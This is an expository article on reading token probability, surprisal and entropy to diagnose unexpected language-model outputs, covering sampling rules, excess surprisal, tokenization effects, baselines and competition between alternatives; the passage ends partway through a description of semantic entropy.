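# Using token probability and surprisal to diagnose unexpected language model outputs

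## Token probability, surprisal and entropy

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such models and write by repeating that prediction. Since every position in the output has a probability, anyone with access to the numbers can go back over a strange answer and check how expected each part of it was. The usual measure is surprisal, which is close to zero for a piece of text with a probability near one and large for an improbable piece. Surprisal is easy to calculate, and a spike in it might mark the place where an output left its expected course. Whether it does is harder to determine, because that depends on details of how models produce text.

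### From a context to the next token

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most common words are a single token. Tokenizers split words in other languages into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A token's context is everything that precedes it, including the user's prompt.

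For a given context, the network computes one real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which in current models often has more than a hundred thousand entries. Logits can be negative and need not add up to a fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

p(token i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

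The textbook's running example uses the context "So long and thanks for" and a simplified vocabulary of four tokens. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61. Dividing each by their sum, about 7.49, gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all four would not change the probabilities. An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, however absurd the token would be in context.

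The program then picks one token, say "all", appends it to the context and runs the network again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, the new distribution has "the" at 0.77, "your" at 0.17, "our" at 0.04 and "of" at 0.02. The loop continues until the program picks a special end token. The loop never removes a token, so an odd token becomes part of the context for everything after it.

The model learns the weights that produce its logits during training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it on instructions with good responses, preferences between responses, and problems with checkable answers. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns match how often its answers are right. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns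 a probability of 0.7.

### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability:

s = −ln p(token | context)

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The natural logarithm gives surprisal in nats, and a base-2 logarithm gives it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Surprisal (bits) |
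|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.32 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.97 |

Each time a token's probability halves, its surprisal rises by one bit. Probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001 are hard to tell apart on a plot of raw probability because both are close to zero, but the first is fifty times the second, and their surprisals differ by nearly four nats (about 5.6 bits). Surprisal is also the training loss in pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin define the loss at each position as the negative log probability of the actual next token, so pretraining reduces the average surprisal of real text.

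Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could come next, each weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σ p ln p

For the four-token example, the entropy is 1.21 nats. The maximum for four tokens is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, when all four are equally likely, and the minimum is zero, when one token has all the probability. Raising e to the entropy gives a number that is easier to interpret. Here it is about 3.4, which means the position is as uncertain as a choice among 3.4 equally likely options. Entropy describes the position before the program picks a token, while surprisal describes the token it picks, so the two can differ. "That" has a surprisal of 2.5 nats at a position whose entropy is 1.2. The difference, called the excess surprisal, is one way to judge whether a token was unusual for its position. Uncertainty can come from competition between a few candidates or from probability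 spread thinly over many, and the entropy alone does not distinguish the two.

Surprisal and entropy predate computer-generated text. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) chose a logarithmic measure of information largely for convenience, since engineering quantities such as time and bandwidth tend to vary with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) treats the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits per letter under the most efficient encoding. To estimate it, Shannon had people guess a text one letter at a time. In the round that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the player guessed "THE" without help but had to be given the first three letters of "ROOM" before guessing the M. The record of guesses is roughly a surprisal trace produced by a person instead of a network, with misses clustered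 at the beginnings of words and wherever many continuations would fit.

The term "surprisal" dates to a 1951 report by Edward Samson. John Hale (2001) and Roger Levy (2008) later applied it to human reading, proposing that a word becomes harder to read as its surprisal given the preceding words increases.

### Whole texts and single positions

The probability of a text follows from the probabilities of its tokens by the chain rule: multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens:

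−ln P(x_1 … x_n) = s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n

In the textbook's example, "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or 0.34, and a surprisal of 0.82 + 0.26, or 1.08 nats. The probability of a finished text includes one more factor, the probability of the end token after the last word, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains in detail. Without that factor, the product is the combined probability of all texts that start with those words.

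Because surprisal is never negative, a passage's total surprisal can only grow as tokens are added, and it becomes very large over any realistic length. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) measured how probable ordinary human-written web text was under GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. It reported the results as perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal per token. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, or about 2.5 nats per token. At that rate, a 200-token passage has a total surprisal of about 500 nats and a probability of about 10^−219. Text that GPT-2 wrote by taking the most probable token at every step had a perplexity of 1.50, and even 200 tokens of that have a probability of only about 10^−35. A stronger model would give human text a lower perplexity, but no model brings it close to 1.

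Every long answer has a tiny probability, including the good ones, so the tiny probability of a whole answer isn't evidence of anything. It can be informative to see whether a few tokens account for much of the answer's total surprisal, and which tokens those are.

### How the program picks a token

The network supplies the distribution, and a separate rule, which the developer or user can set, selects a token from it. This rule matters for diagnosis because it determines which improbable tokens can appear in the text.

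Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model and context give the same text every time. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability. Temperature divides every logit by a number τ before the softmax. A τ below 1 increases the differences between logits and favors the most probable tokens, while a τ above 1 flattens the distribution. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales the kept probabilities to sum to one. Top-p truncation, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p, and rescales in the same way. Here is the four-token distribution under each rule.

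| Setting | all | the | your | that | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.34 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 | 1.01 |

Under top-p, "all" and "the" total only 0.77, so the set also includes "your", which brings the total to 0.92 and completes it. The table also shows why a token's probability can mislead when it is reported without the sampling settings. "That" has a probability of 0.08 in the model's own distribution, 0.02 at temperature 0.5 and zero under either truncation. The natural reference for diagnosis is the model's own distribution, at temperature 1 and before truncation, and anyone reading logged probabilities should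 first check which version the software recorded.

Truncation removes low-probability tokens, which softmax cannot set to zero. Each is very unlikely, but there are tens of thousands of them, and together they hold enough probability to be sampled regularly. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the incoherence of text from plain random sampling to this unreliable tail. In their tests, such text had a perplexity of 22.73, well above the 12.38 of human writing, apparently because one stray token creates an odd context that leads to more of them. Greedy decoding was too repetitive instead, with about 74% of its passages ending in a loop. Top-p sampling at 0.95 had a perplexity of 13.13, close to the human figure. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson and Koller, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why truncation works, which is that discarding every token below a suitable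 probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token has a nonzero probability in real language.

Top-k sampling is limited by its fixed number of candidates. A small k excludes most of the reasonable tokens when there are hundreds of them, and a large k admits bad candidates when only one or two tokens are reasonable. Rescaling then raises the probability of those bad candidates. Top-p instead adjusts the number of candidates to the shape of the distribution. Users often combine these settings, but truncation does not compensate for a very high temperature. Lecture slides by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) include a sample from Mistral-7B at temperature 3, limited to the top 40 tokens, in which the text moves from a professor's phone call to half a planet west within a few lines.

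### Reading a surprisal trace

Suppose a user asks a model for one sentence about a lighthouse keeper and gets "The lighthouse keeper retired after a marmalade accident." The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has split "marmalade" in two. The numbers below are invented.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Entropy at the position (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.40 | 0.92 | 2.1 |
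| lighthouse | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| keeper | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| retired | 0.02 | 3.91 | 4.6 |
| after | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.7 |
| a | 0.30 | 1.20 | 3.0 |
| mar | 0.0004 | 7.82 | 4.8 |
| malade | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| accident | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.6 |
| . | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.7 |
| (end) | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.6 |

The total is 20.0 nats, or a probability of about one in 500 million, but even an ordinary sentence can have a low total probability. If we replace "marmalade accident" with "long career" and give those two words probabilities of 0.25 and 0.30, leaving the other probabilities unchanged, the total is still 11.7 nats, or about one in 125,000.

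The trace is more useful when read position by position. It has two peaks, at "retired" and at "mar". The peak at "retired" is harmless because many verbs could plausibly describe what a keeper does, so no single verb has much probability. Its surprisal of 3.9 nats is a little below the average for that position. The surprisal of "mar" is three nats above the average for its position and makes up well over a third of the total.

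The trace drops almost to zero right after the peak, because once "mar" is in the text, "malade" is almost the only likely continuation. A reader who looked only at "malade" would think the word was expected. The surprisal of the whole word is the sum over both pieces, 7.9 nats, and nearly all of it comes from "mar". Similarly, when a model begins an unlikely passage and continues it fluently, the surprisal is concentrated where the passage begins, and the rest can look ordinary.

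A token's probability and surprisal also depend on the whole context. If the user had asked for a sentence with marmalade in it, the probability of "mar" in the same sentence might have been 0.3 and its surprisal 1.2 nats. The user may not see all of the context. Developers commonly put a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before the user's text, and the one for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Anyone who computes surprisal without the system prompt is using a different context from the one that produced the answer, and may find a peak that wasn't there in the original run.

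## Deciding whether a token was unlikely

A token with a probability of 0.05 has a surprisal of about 3 nats. Such a token would be odd after "The capital of France is", where one continuation has nearly all the probability, but it could be the most probable token after "The lighthouse keeper", where many verbs fit. A cutoff on raw surprisal therefore flags ordinary word choices where many words fit, and raising the cutoff to avoid this makes it miss strange tokens where the next word is predictable. The baseline for judging a token's surprisal has to come from that token's own position.

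### Excess surprisal

The entropy H can serve as that baseline, which makes excess surprisal, s − H, a better measure than s alone.

A token with a probability of 0.05 has a surprisal of 3.0 nats. If the only other possible token has a probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.20 nats, so the excess (surprisal minus entropy) is 2.8 nats. If twenty tokens each have a probability of 0.05, the entropy is also 3.0 nats, so the excess for any of them is zero.

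*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, divides the excess by the logarithm of the vocabulary size:

normalized excess = (s − H) / ln(vocabulary size)

The divisor is the highest entropy possible at a position, so the score cannot fall below −1. It has no upper limit, but it rarely exceeded 1 in the post's tests with GPT-2. In ordinary text, surprisal tends to rise and fall with entropy, which keeps the score near zero. The word "somewhat" stands out in "A long time ago, in a galaxy somewhat far away". The division doesn't change which tokens rank highest within a trace, and the divisor differs little between models, since it is ln 50,000 = 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ln 128,000 = 11.8 for one of 128,000. The post does not establish how well the score works for other models and contexts.

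Researchers have scaled the same comparison in other ways. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) divides the excess by the entropy. Min-K%++, a method for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, divides the excess by the standard deviation of the surprisal at that position, according to the formula in *Gap-K%* (2026). It uses log probabilities, so its sign is reversed. *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs* (Shi, Hauer and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a word's log probability lies below that of the most likely word, without using entropy. Here are the values of all these measures for the 5% token at the two positions, with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

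| Measure | One token at 0.95, one at 0.05 | Twenty tokens at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal (nats) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Excess surprisal (nats) | 2.80 | 0 |
| Excess / ln(vocabulary size) | 0.26 | 0 |
| Excess / entropy | 14.1 | 0 |
| Excess / standard deviation | 4.4 | undefined |
| Gap to the most probable token (nats) | 2.94 | 0 |

A score of 4.4 standard deviations would be extraordinary under a normal distribution, but this token comes up once in twenty draws. Surprisal at a predictable position has a very lopsided distribution, so the usual rules of thumb about standard deviations don't apply. Dividing by the entropy has a similar problem, because the result becomes enormous when the entropy is close to zero. Plain excess surprisal in nats is probably the easiest to interpret.

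Excess can also be too low. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The single most likely result of 100 flips is 100 heads, but anyone who saw that result would suspect something was wrong with the coin. Each head has a surprisal of 0.51 nats, while the entropy of a flip is 0.67 nats, so the total surprisal of the run is about 16 nats lower than expected. Meister and colleagues hypothesize that natural-sounding text keeps each word's surprisal close to the entropy at its position. On that view, a long stretch of text with surprisal well below the entropy is also worth checking, for example because the text may have fallen into a loop.

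At temperature 1 without truncation, the average excess is zero by definition. Individual tokens vary around zero, and the variation averages out over a long text. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) simplifies an earlier proof that the average surprisal of sampled text converges on the average entropy along the same text. In the paper's test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, the gap between the two averages vanished as the outputs got longer.

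Other sampling settings shift the average if the analyst computes surprisal and entropy from the model's own distribution. In the four-token example with "all", "the", "your" and "that", the expected excess is −0.20 nats at temperature 0.5 and +0.17 nats at temperature 2. The average over a whole answer is therefore a rough check on whether the settings are what the analyst thinks they are. This check works only for text the model sampled itself, because the average need not be near zero for text from another source.

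### The bound under greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding, the surprisal of the written token can never exceed the entropy. Call its probability p_max. No token has a higher probability, so no token has a surprisal below −ln p_max. The entropy is a weighted average of all the surprisals, and an average cannot be smaller than the smallest value in it:

−ln p_max = Σ p_i (−ln p_max) ≤ Σ p_i (−ln p_i) = H

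The two sides are equal only if every possible token is equally likely. In the four-token example, "all" has a surprisal of 0.82 nats, and the entropy is 1.21 nats.

Because greedy decoding involves no random sampling, a surprisal peak in a greedy answer can only mean that the model had low confidence at that position. If a token has a surprisal of 2.3 nats, even the most probable candidate had a probability of only about 10%, and the entropy at that position was at least 2.3 nats.

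The bound also helps detect mismatches. If a supposedly greedy answer contains a token with positive excess, that token was not the most probable one in the recorded distribution. Either the settings, the context or the recorded probabilities are wrong, or someone inserted the token. A token without positive excess may still not be the most probable one. In the same example, "the" has a surprisal of 1.11 nats, which is below the entropy, even though "all" was more probable. When the log includes the top candidate at each position, comparing the written token with it directly is a more sensitive test.

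### Rare tokens that chance produces

With random sampling, rare tokens are bound to turn up if the answer is long enough. Suppose that at every position, 0.1% of the probability belongs to a tail of tokens that nobody would expect. The chance that an answer of n tokens contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

If each token has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being a strange one, the chance of finding at least one is 18% in a 200-token answer and about 86% in a 2,000-token answer. The longer answer would contain two on average, and a reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens would contain about twenty. An analyst who searches a long answer for its strangest token will therefore nearly always find a strange one, even if nothing went wrong.

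The total probability of rare tokens varies from position to position. The expected number of rare tokens in an output is the sum of these probabilities over all positions, and most of it comes from open positions, where many tokens are plausible.

For a single token, we can calculate how often the position would produce a token at least that unlikely by summing the probabilities of every token no more probable than the one in the text. At the position with a 95% favorite, the result for the 5% token is 0.05. At the position with twenty equally likely tokens, it is 1 because the sum includes all of them. In text sampled from the recorded distribution, results of 0.001 or less occur at most once per thousand tokens on average. If they occur at exactly that rate, about a third of 2,000-token answers contain three or more, so three are consistent with chance, though twenty would be hard to explain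 that way.

All of this assumes that the program can sample from the tail of the distribution, which truncation prevents. Top-p sampling at 0.9, for example, cannot select a token from the last 0.1% of the distribution. Such a token would be unremarkable in a long answer sampled without truncation, but under top-p sampling at 0.9 it would be evidence of a fault.

An unlikely token also isn't necessarily a bad one. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson and colleagues compared truncation rules on GPT-2 XL's predictions after the word "Taylor". Their own method, which accounts for errors that the network's output layer can cause, rejected some implausible high-probability tokens and accepted many plausible low-probability ones, which no single probability cutoff could do.

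### Entropy baselines for a model's own answers

The normal level of entropy depends heavily on who wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured entropy for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger chat model from Meta. The median was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat answers, where nearly all positions were below 1 nat, and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text without chat formatting.

An entropy of 1.74 nats corresponds to a choice among 5.7 equally likely tokens. At 0.02 nats, the most probable token must have at least 99.7% of the probability, and every alternative must have a surprisal of at least 5.8 nats. Any token except the most probable one would therefore produce a tall surprisal peak at half the positions in a typical answer. Those peaks are rare because the program almost always picks the most probable token.

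A threshold set on web text is too high for answers like these. Human web text averages about 2.5 nats per token under GPT-2. If a chat model's answers normally average 0.3 nats (an invented figure), their average could triple to 0.9 nats and still be far below a limit of 2.5. A threshold that suits the model's own answers is too low for web text. An alarm set at an entropy of 1 nat would go off at very few positions in such an answer, but at more than half the positions in a web page.

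Comparing chat answers with web text changes the author, the format and the subject at once. To separate the effects of author and format, Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama and four other broadly comparable chat models 20 open questions, such as how vaccines work. Llama then processed all the answers in three formats: as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn and as plain text. Its entropy was clearly lowest on its own answers in every format, and the gap was widest in the assistant's turn. For the base model, the version of Llama before post-training, entropy on the chat version's answers did not stand out, and the format made only a modest difference.

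Llama's answers might be easier to predict than the other models' answers. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by running every pairing of the five models, and each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. They also measured the entropy of five chat models in simulated conversations and found it was lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's. A small Qwen model wrote the user's turns, so this result doesn't separate the effect of role from that of authorship, but the experiment with three formats shows that each has its own effect.

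The advantage for a model's own text grows with size, from essentially none at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. When Llama wrote as a pirate or a scientist, its entropy on that text was lowest when it processed the text under the same instruction. Entropy was lower still for the default assistant. A system prompt that sets up a character therefore needs its own baseline.

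Post-training produces most of this pattern. Asvin G. and Lindsey studied OLMo-3 32B, whose intermediate versions are public, and found no advantage for the model's own text before post-training. After supervised fine-tuning on example responses, the advantage appeared only in the assistant's turn. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, extended it to all three formats. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers increased it further.

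Yang and colleagues measured how much the training stages lower entropy overall. They report e raised to the average entropy, which is roughly the number of options at each step. This value was two to five times lower in chat models than in their base models, and at the start of an answer the difference could be as large as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the chat model. The contribution of each stage varied between models, so a baseline from one model's training stages is a poor guide to another's. In story writing with the older OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning lowered the value by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version, compared with 14.9% and 25.6% in the 13-billion version. In another published series of models, supervised fine-tuning reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO lowered it only slightly further, to 2.17. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes a larger effect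 to DPO in Zephyr, where average entropy fell by 34%, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats.

These absolute values aren't comparable with each other either. Yang and colleagues truncated the distribution at top-p 0.9 before computing entropy, and *The Alignment Tax* used only the ten most probable tokens, rescaled to sum to one. Both procedures can only lower the entropy. Anyone who can see only a few top candidates has the same problem but can bound the error. If the listed tokens leave a probability r unaccounted for, treating the remainder as a single token gives a minimum for the entropy. The true value exceeds that minimum by at most r times the logarithm of the number of unlisted tokens. With 2% missing and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is up to 0.24 nats, many times the median for Llama's answers.

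The baseline also changes within an answer. Yang and colleagues found that entropy usually declines as a model continues its own text, and rises again when they replace the preceding text with random tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the more a token's surprisal exceeded the entropy, the more the entropy rose at the next position, which they attribute partly to an internal representation of surprise. So the baseline is higher right after a surprisal peak than before it, and a surprisal that would have been notable earlier may be normal there.

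Most of this evidence comes from models well behind the current frontier giving short answers to simple questions. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose contexts alternate between the model's own writing and files, search results or error messages. A single baseline for both kinds of text would describe neither well. It makes more sense to collect normal runs of the same system with the same settings and compute separate baselines for text the model wrote and text it read.

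### Tokens, words and characters

People who investigate a strange output usually want to know about a word, but the record contains tokens. The obvious conversion seems to be adding up the surprisals of the word's tokens, as with "marmalade" in the lighthouse example. Averaging over its two tokens would turn the word's 7.9 nats into 3.9 and hide the peak. Excess surprisal can be summed the same way. The surprisal of "mar" is 3.0 nats above the entropy at its position and that of "malade" is 0.25 below, so the word's excess is about 2.8 nats.

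The sum can make a word look more likely than it is, because many tokenizers mark where a word begins but not where it ends. The token for "John" is also the start of "Johnson" and "Johnathan", so its probability includes theirs. The sum can even rank two words in the wrong order. If a tokenizer splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", the probability of "matron" is calculated as the probability of "mat" times a number no greater than one, so "matron" can never come out more likely than "mat", whatever the context. In an example that Shi and colleagues take from earlier work, their corrected method gives "mat" a surprisal of 15.4 and "matron" only 13.8.

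The correction they describe, which Pimentel and Meister proposed in 2024, multiplies the word's probability by a ratio:

P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(a new word starts after it) / P(a new word starts here)

Suppose the token for "John" has a probability of 0.010, and the probability that the next token starts a new word is 0.98 just before "John" and 0.6 just after it. The corrected probability is 0.010 × 0.6 / 0.98 ≈ 0.0061, which raises the surprisal from 4.6 to 5.1 nats. The calculation requires the full distribution at both positions, which many services don't provide.

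The same characters can also correspond to several sequences of tokens. A model could write "marmalade" as "mar" and "malade" or, much less probably, as "m", "arm" and "alade". Softmax gives each sequence some probability, and the probability of the characters is the sum over all of them. The surprisal of the recorded sequence is therefore an upper bound on the surprisal of the string. If the model writes the unusual version, its trace will have a peak that readers of the finished text can't see. Retokenizing the text would normally produce the standard split, and the peak would disappear or move.

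Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, conclude that surprisal has no definite value until someone chooses a unit. In their example, GPT-2 splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", a common linguistic standard splits it into "do" and "n't", and a rule that cuts only at spaces leaves it whole. To move from tokens to another unit, they generally add up the probabilities of all the token sequences that correspond to it. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) had defined surprisal for any stretch of characters, given the characters before it, even if the stretch doesn't line up with token boundaries. For example, GPT-2 splits "Predictive" after the first letter, so its token probabilities alone don't give the surprisal of "Pre".

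The choice of unit can change what an analysis finds. Kiegeland and colleagues used GPT-2 Small to predict how long 46 people looked at each part of short Wikipedia passages. Surprisal clearly improved predictions of total reading time for words, under several definitions of a word, but not for single characters. They ask researchers to choose the unit deliberately and state it, instead of defaulting to the tokenizer's units.

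They also consider tokens a natural unit when the subject is the model itself, as it usually is in diagnosis, since the program drew tokens one at a time. A report on a strange answer can give the surprisal of the token "mar" and add the surprisal of "marmalade", labeled as a word. Comparing models takes more care because two tokenizers can split the same answer into different numbers of pieces, which changes the surprisal per token even if the whole answer is equally probable under both models. Yang and colleagues therefore treat differences in size between model families only as patterns. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of characters gives both models the same unit.

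## Low confidence and competition between alternatives

Excess surprisal measures how unusual a token was for its position, but it does not describe the alternatives. When confidence is low, even the most probable token has a modest probability. This can happen through competition, where a few identifiable alternatives hold most of the probability. If two names share most of it, for example, an analyst can examine what made each one likely. It can also happen through a diffuse spread, where many alternatives each hold a little. If sixty words share the probability, there may be no particular rival to examine.

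### Two positions with the same top token

Suppose that at position A, the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38, and 22 others have 0.01 each. At position B, one token has 0.40 and 60 others have 0.01 each.

| Measure | A (competition) | B (diffuse spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the top token (nats) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Margin between the top two | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Combined probability of the top two | 0.78 | 0.41 |
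| Entropy (nats) | 1.75 | 3.13 |
| Effective number of options (e to the entropy) | 5.7 | 22.9 |
| Variance of the surprisal (nats²) | 2.30 | 3.27 |

In a greedy answer, the surprisal trace would look the same at positions A and B, but repeated sampling would distinguish them. In ten draws at A, the top token would appear about four times and the runner-up almost as often. At B, the top token would also appear about four times, but the other six draws would mostly differ from each other.

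The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities, and it identifies near-ties. Raising the runner-up's logit by a little over 0.05 would reverse the order at A, while B would need a change of about 3.7. A slight rewording of the prompt could therefore change a greedy answer at A. But the margin doesn't reflect how probability is spread below second place. Twenty tokens at 0.05 each have a margin of zero, the same as an exact two-way tie. B's margin of 0.39 could also come from a position with only two serious candidates, one at 0.69 and the other at 0.30. The margin is also a poor guide to mistakes. In *UT-ACA* (2026), the gap between the two highest logits was close to chance at separating correct tokens from uncertain ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

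Entropy is calculated from the whole distribution, so it reflects the long list of alternatives at B, but it doesn't show how evenly the probability is spread. A position with one token at 0.80 and the remaining 0.20 spread evenly over 510 others has the same entropy as A, 1.75 nats, and the same 5.7 effective options, even though it has a clear favorite and A doesn't. The 5.7 also doesn't match any actual count of tokens at A, which has two serious candidates and 24 possible ones.

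The most direct test for competition is to check that the top few tokens have a high combined probability and that the top token alone has a modest one. Without the second check, a distribution dominated by a single token would also pass.

Reading a printed list of the leading candidates and their probabilities is a safer way to judge the shape of the distribution than combining entropy with varentropy, the variance of the surprisal. *LogitScope* (2026), a software tool for computing such measures, interprets high entropy with high varentropy as several plausible alternatives. For this pair, that rule gives the wrong position, since B is higher on both. The rule also misses the case of twenty equally likely tokens, which have a varentropy of zero.

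### What the alternatives are

The figures for A would be the same whether its two leading tokens began two wordings of one answer, two acceptable answers, or a right answer and a wrong one. Reading the candidate tokens sometimes shows which case applies, but often the first token is not enough to tell.

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though many people answer 10. If the most probable next tokens after "The ball costs" are "5" and "10", the right answer is competing with a wrong one. If they are "10" and "$", the second might begin "$0.10", which is the same wrong answer in another form. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) uses "10 cents" and "$0.10" as an example of different outputs with the same meaning. However, "$" could also begin "$0.05", in which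 case the two prices compete a few tokens later.

Sometimes all the leading candidates are acceptable. The request "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two good answers, the Royalists and the Parliamentarians, and a well-informed model need not favor either. The Royalists were also called Cavaliers, and the Parliamentarians Roundheads, so the candidates at a single position can include both different answers and different names for the same answer.

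An instruction can also compete with a pattern learned in training. Suppose a system prompt asks for dates with the day first, and the model has to write 4 July 2026 in numerals. The date should begin with "4", but in the American order it begins with "7". Either choice produces a plausible date, so a reader may never notice the mistake. The distribution alone doesn't show how much the instruction affected each candidate's probability, but an analyst can find out by removing the instruction and computing the probabilities again. If the probability of "4" drops from 0.40 to 0.03 (invented numbers), the instruction accounted for most of it.

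When alternative answers start with the same token, that token's probability doesn't show how closely they compete. For example, a model asked who was US president when the Berlin Wall fell might give "George" a probability of 0.97. The next tokens distinguish George H. W. Bush, who was president, from his son George W. Bush, and the two could be nearly tied. An analyst who checked only the first token would conclude that the model was confident.

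This is a risk for any measure that looks at a single position. *The First Token Knows* (2026) computes a confidence score at the first token that carries the content of the answer, after skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". It keeps the 100 most probable tokens, rescales them to sum to one, and takes

confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

The score is 0.62 for A and 0.32 for B, so it separates competition from diffuse spread here. For "George", it would be close to 1 whatever happened at the next token. Following each leading candidate until the answers diverge avoids this problem but requires a few more runs of the model.

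### Surface-form competition

When a likely answer can be worded in many ways, each wording can look unlikely. If a model gives an answer a total probability of 0.8, split equally among eight wordings, each wording has a probability of 0.1. Each wording then has a surprisal of 2.3 nats, compared with 0.22 nats for the answer as a whole.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied this effect in multiple-choice tests, where a program picks the option whose exact wording has the highest probability. One question asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but "bathtub" is a more common way to express a correct answer, and its probability does not count toward any option. Options with rare wordings lose the most probability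 this way. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A.".

Their correction divides out how common the wording is:

score = P(option | question) / P(option | generic prompt)

The generic prompt is a short string that suits the task without containing the question, such as "? the answer is:". In an invented example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0002 after the question and 0.000001 after the generic prompt, while "puddle" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.0001 after the generic prompt. "Puddle" is five times as probable after the question, but dividing each answer's first probability by its second gives "puddle" a score of 10 and "whirlpool bath" a score of 200.

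With the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a science test. It lowered accuracy on some other tests, including the easier half of a set of school science questions, where accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. The models tested lacked today's post-training, so the sizes of the gains are a poor guide to current assistants. The arithmetic behind the effect still applies to any model that divides probability among strings.

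*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures competition between wordings by adding up the probability that goes to synonyms of the answer options instead of the options themselves. Adding the probability of synonyms to their options can't change which option ranks first if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, all other strings share at most 0.15. Even if all of that belonged to the second option, it would reach only 0.40.

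The same check works on a list of candidate tokens. At A, the tokens below the top two have a combined probability of 0.22, which exceeds the margin of 0.02, so grouping the tokens by meaning could change the order. The order could also change at B, where the remaining tokens total 0.59 and the margin is 0.39.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy applies this grouping to complete answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group sampled answers by meaning and then calculate the entropy over the groups. The procedure has five steps:

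1. Sample several answers to the same question. The main experiments used ten.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
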